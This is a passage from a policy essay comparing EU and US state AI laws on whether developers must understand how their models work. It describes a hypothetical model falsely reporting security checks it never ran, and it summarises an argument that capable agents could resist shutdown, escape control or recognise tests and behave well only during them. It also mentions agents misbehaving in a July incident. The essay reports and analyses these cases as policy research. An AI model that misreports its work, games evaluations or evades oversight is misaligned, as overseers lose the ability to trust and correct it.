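- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its equipment against cyberattack.

Nothing in this list requires an explanation of the model's behaviour. But the state of the art changes, and if internal audits became a standard way to evaluate models, a provider that never looked inside its model might breach Article 55 without any change to the article's wording.

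*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

The code comes closest to requiring mechanistic understanding in its rules on outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that companies that sign the code must have independent experts assess a model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable experts after a reasonable effort. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. Interpretability researchers need this kind of access, but evaluators may still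 be unable to explain the activations after studying them.

How much access outside evaluators get is also uncertain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They say that these evaluators often have limited access, little information and not enough time.

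### What applies in December 2026

| Provision | Who has to know what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Staff should know enough to use AI sensibly | Applies, in weaker form since 27 July |
| Article 14 | Overseers must know what a system can and cannot do | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws |
| Article 55 | Providers must know how a model performs in tests and what systemic risks it poses | Applies, unchanged |
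| Article 86 | Deployers must know the system's role and the main elements of a decision | Not postponed, but its effect is unclear |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

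Article 86 covers decisions by high-risk systems. The amended dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A borrower who is refused a loan could argue that her right under Article 86 already exists, and the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

The EU delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, partly because of late technical standards, which are supposed to set out how providers can meet requirements such as Article 14. The delay is an example of the pacing problem, since legislators set the requirements before experts had agreed on how to satisfy them.

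From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break the law even if it did not intend its system for this, provided that such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider therefore has to know what its system is likely to do, but not how the system does it.

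### California, New York and Illinois

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that all three use the same basic template. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

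The laws mainly address catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Testing | The developer chooses the methods | The developer chooses the methods | The developer chooses the methods |
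| Public disclosure | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Reports on internal use | Every quarter, to the state | Every quarter, to the state | Regularly, to the state |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

All three laws require the developer to write and follow a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, but none sets a test that a model must pass. In Illinois the developer must report within 24 hours any incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

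Two law firms describe the Illinois audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit. A compliance audit gives less assurance, because a developer whose framework calls for 500 tests can pass by running all 500, even if the tests were poor.

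The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to be audited.

### Releasing a model that nobody can explain

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so that all four laws cover it. In about 1 of every 2,000 programming tasks, the model claims to have run a security check that it did not run. The company's researchers cannot find the cause, but they add a monitor that catches 90% of the false claims, so users now see a false claim in about 1 of every 20,000 tasks.

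The company may still release the model in the EU. Under Article 55, it has to document its tests, consider whether the fault adds to a systemic risk, and reduce any such risk. If it has signed the code of practice, it also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable, using criteria it largely sets itself. From December 2027, if a customer builds the model into a high-risk system, the people overseeing that system should know about the false claims.

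The company may also release the model in California once it has published a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so if the fault is relevant to such a risk, the company cannot say that it has found and removed the cause. It can say that it has made the model's false claims ten times rarer and does not know the cause.

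New York will allow the same from January. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law drops the ban and follows California's template. The ban could have stopped some releases, although a developer could have complied by showing that the risk was low, without explaining the fault.

In Illinois, starting in 2028, an auditor will also check whether the company has followed its framework. If the company had promised in its framework to explain any deceptive behaviour before release, it would have to keep that promise. It could therefore have a legal duty to understand the mechanism behind the behaviour, but only because it had volunteered to, and a cautious lawyer would advise against that. Anyone the model harmed might still be able to sue under ordinary liability law.

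### The case for leaving the box closed

In a 2018 article, "The Fallacy of Inscrutability", the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that people can understand any software system at least partly, through its design and purpose or through its inputs, outputs and effects, even if they can't follow every step. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for some use. Kroll wanted policy to make developers disclose the assumptions and evidence behind that decision, instead of demanding an explanation for each thing the system does. In his view, outsiders often don't understand a system because powerful organisations withhold information about it.

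For a bank's loan software, this would mean asking which past loans the developers used, what error rate they accepted and whether they checked it for different groups of borrowers. These are good questions, and the bank can answer them without interpretability. They are harder to answer for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot show that it is good enough for a use nobody has thought of yet.

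Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, starts from nearly the opposite premise in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He calls neural networks emergent orders, meaning that, like markets, they result from human action but not human design. Training searches for whatever works, whether or not people can follow it. He also relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that even with perfect information about some systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out all of their steps.

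A US Senate policy paper suggested that opaque systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. In response, Ball concludes that rules expecting perfect explainability will not age well, though he accepts that engineers will probably make neural networks fairly predictable.

Ball's conclusion is more convincing than his argument. Computational irreducibility may rule out a short account of everything a model does, but it does not rule out answering particular questions, such as how a model got from Dallas to Austin. None of the laws described above requires perfect explainability, so his argument mostly supports what legislators have already done.

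Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus less on the model itself. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that society will adopt AI over decades, as it did electricity, and that policy should aim for resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from any kind of damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends emails to trick people into giving up their passwords. A model cannot distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketing department's, so safeguards inside the model will miss much of the misuse. Email filters and secure logins protect people regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, because these would help under many forecasts. They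 oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

The July attack partly supports them, because the public learned of it from the victim before the developer knew that its agents were responsible. But it also weakens their argument about slow adoption, since an attack that starts in a developer's own test doesn't depend on how quickly other organisations adopt AI. Resilience also does little against damage that people can't recover from.

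### Agents that may be unsafe to test

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made that objection in "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, April 2024), which is about agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind might resist people who could switch it off or change its goal, because either would reduce its chance of achieving its original goal.

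They argue that a safety test on such an agent would be either dangerous or uninformative. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape human control, it may take it. If they give it a fake chance, it may recognise the test and behave well. Suppose that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent would escape if it could. An unsafe agent passes the test only if it recognises it, with probability r, and a safe agent always passes. After a pass, the chance that the agent is unsafe is

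0.2r ÷ (0.2r + 0.8)

If r is 0.5, the chance falls from 20% to about 11%. If r is 1, it stays at 20%, so the regulator has learned nothing.

Cohen and his colleagues concluded that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. Bengio, one of those colleagues, also helped write the EU's code of practice, which has no such ban. The Act bans ten practices, but these are defined by particular uses and outputs, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, rather than by how capable a model is.

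The argument is sound for an agent that recognises every test, but existing agents do not, as OpenAI's agent showed by misbehaving during one in July. Deciding when the ban should start to apply is harder, because a regulator would have to know that an agent was too capable to test before anyone had built it, and estimates of capability based on computing power are rough.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can control a capable agent by limiting what it can reach, as they do with other software. The main disagreement is over whether such limits would hold against an agent more capable than its overseers. A mechanistic account of the agent's goals could help settle this without giving the agent a chance to escape, so the laws' omission of mechanisms is hardest to defend here.

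### What regulators can find out

Regulating outcomes works only if regulators learn what the outcomes are, and most of what regulators know comes from the developers. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York receive summaries of the risks but not the test data behind them, and have no independent way to verify what a company reports. They call this circular, because regulators need information to know what to look for, and only a regulator's powers could force a company to provide it.

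The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can request documents and evaluate a model itself, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus has expanded its role in enforcement. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Office can impose payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. A company with a daily turnover of €10 million could owe €500,000 a day, and the total would pass the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation within about two days.

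These powers depend on the skill of the people who use them, and even specialists struggled to investigate the July attack. In Illinois, incident reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which would need similar specialists to judge whether a developer's account was complete. Illinois and California also protect employees who report safety problems. These reports are valuable because the company does not control them, but employees can only report problems that someone inside has noticed.

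Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to regulate. The EU's Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act does cover some internal use, because the exception for purely internal processes excludes models with systemic risk. But according to Kwon and Casper, providers owe a detailed report only when a model goes on the market, and until then the main document is a general safety framework.

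California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use, but some duties apply only when a company uses a model "extensively", a word that neither law defines. A company might say that 30 engineers working with an agent is not extensive use, even if the agent can start training runs. The quarterly summaries also go out of date quickly. A company that updates its internal model every week will have used about 13 versions by the time the next summary is due.

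Faster reporting helps only once the developer knows something has happened. Suppose the July attack had counted as a reportable incident in all three states, and their laws had all been in force. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, the company would have had until 23 July to report it in New York and Illinois, and until 4 August in California. By 23 July, the attack had been over for ten days.
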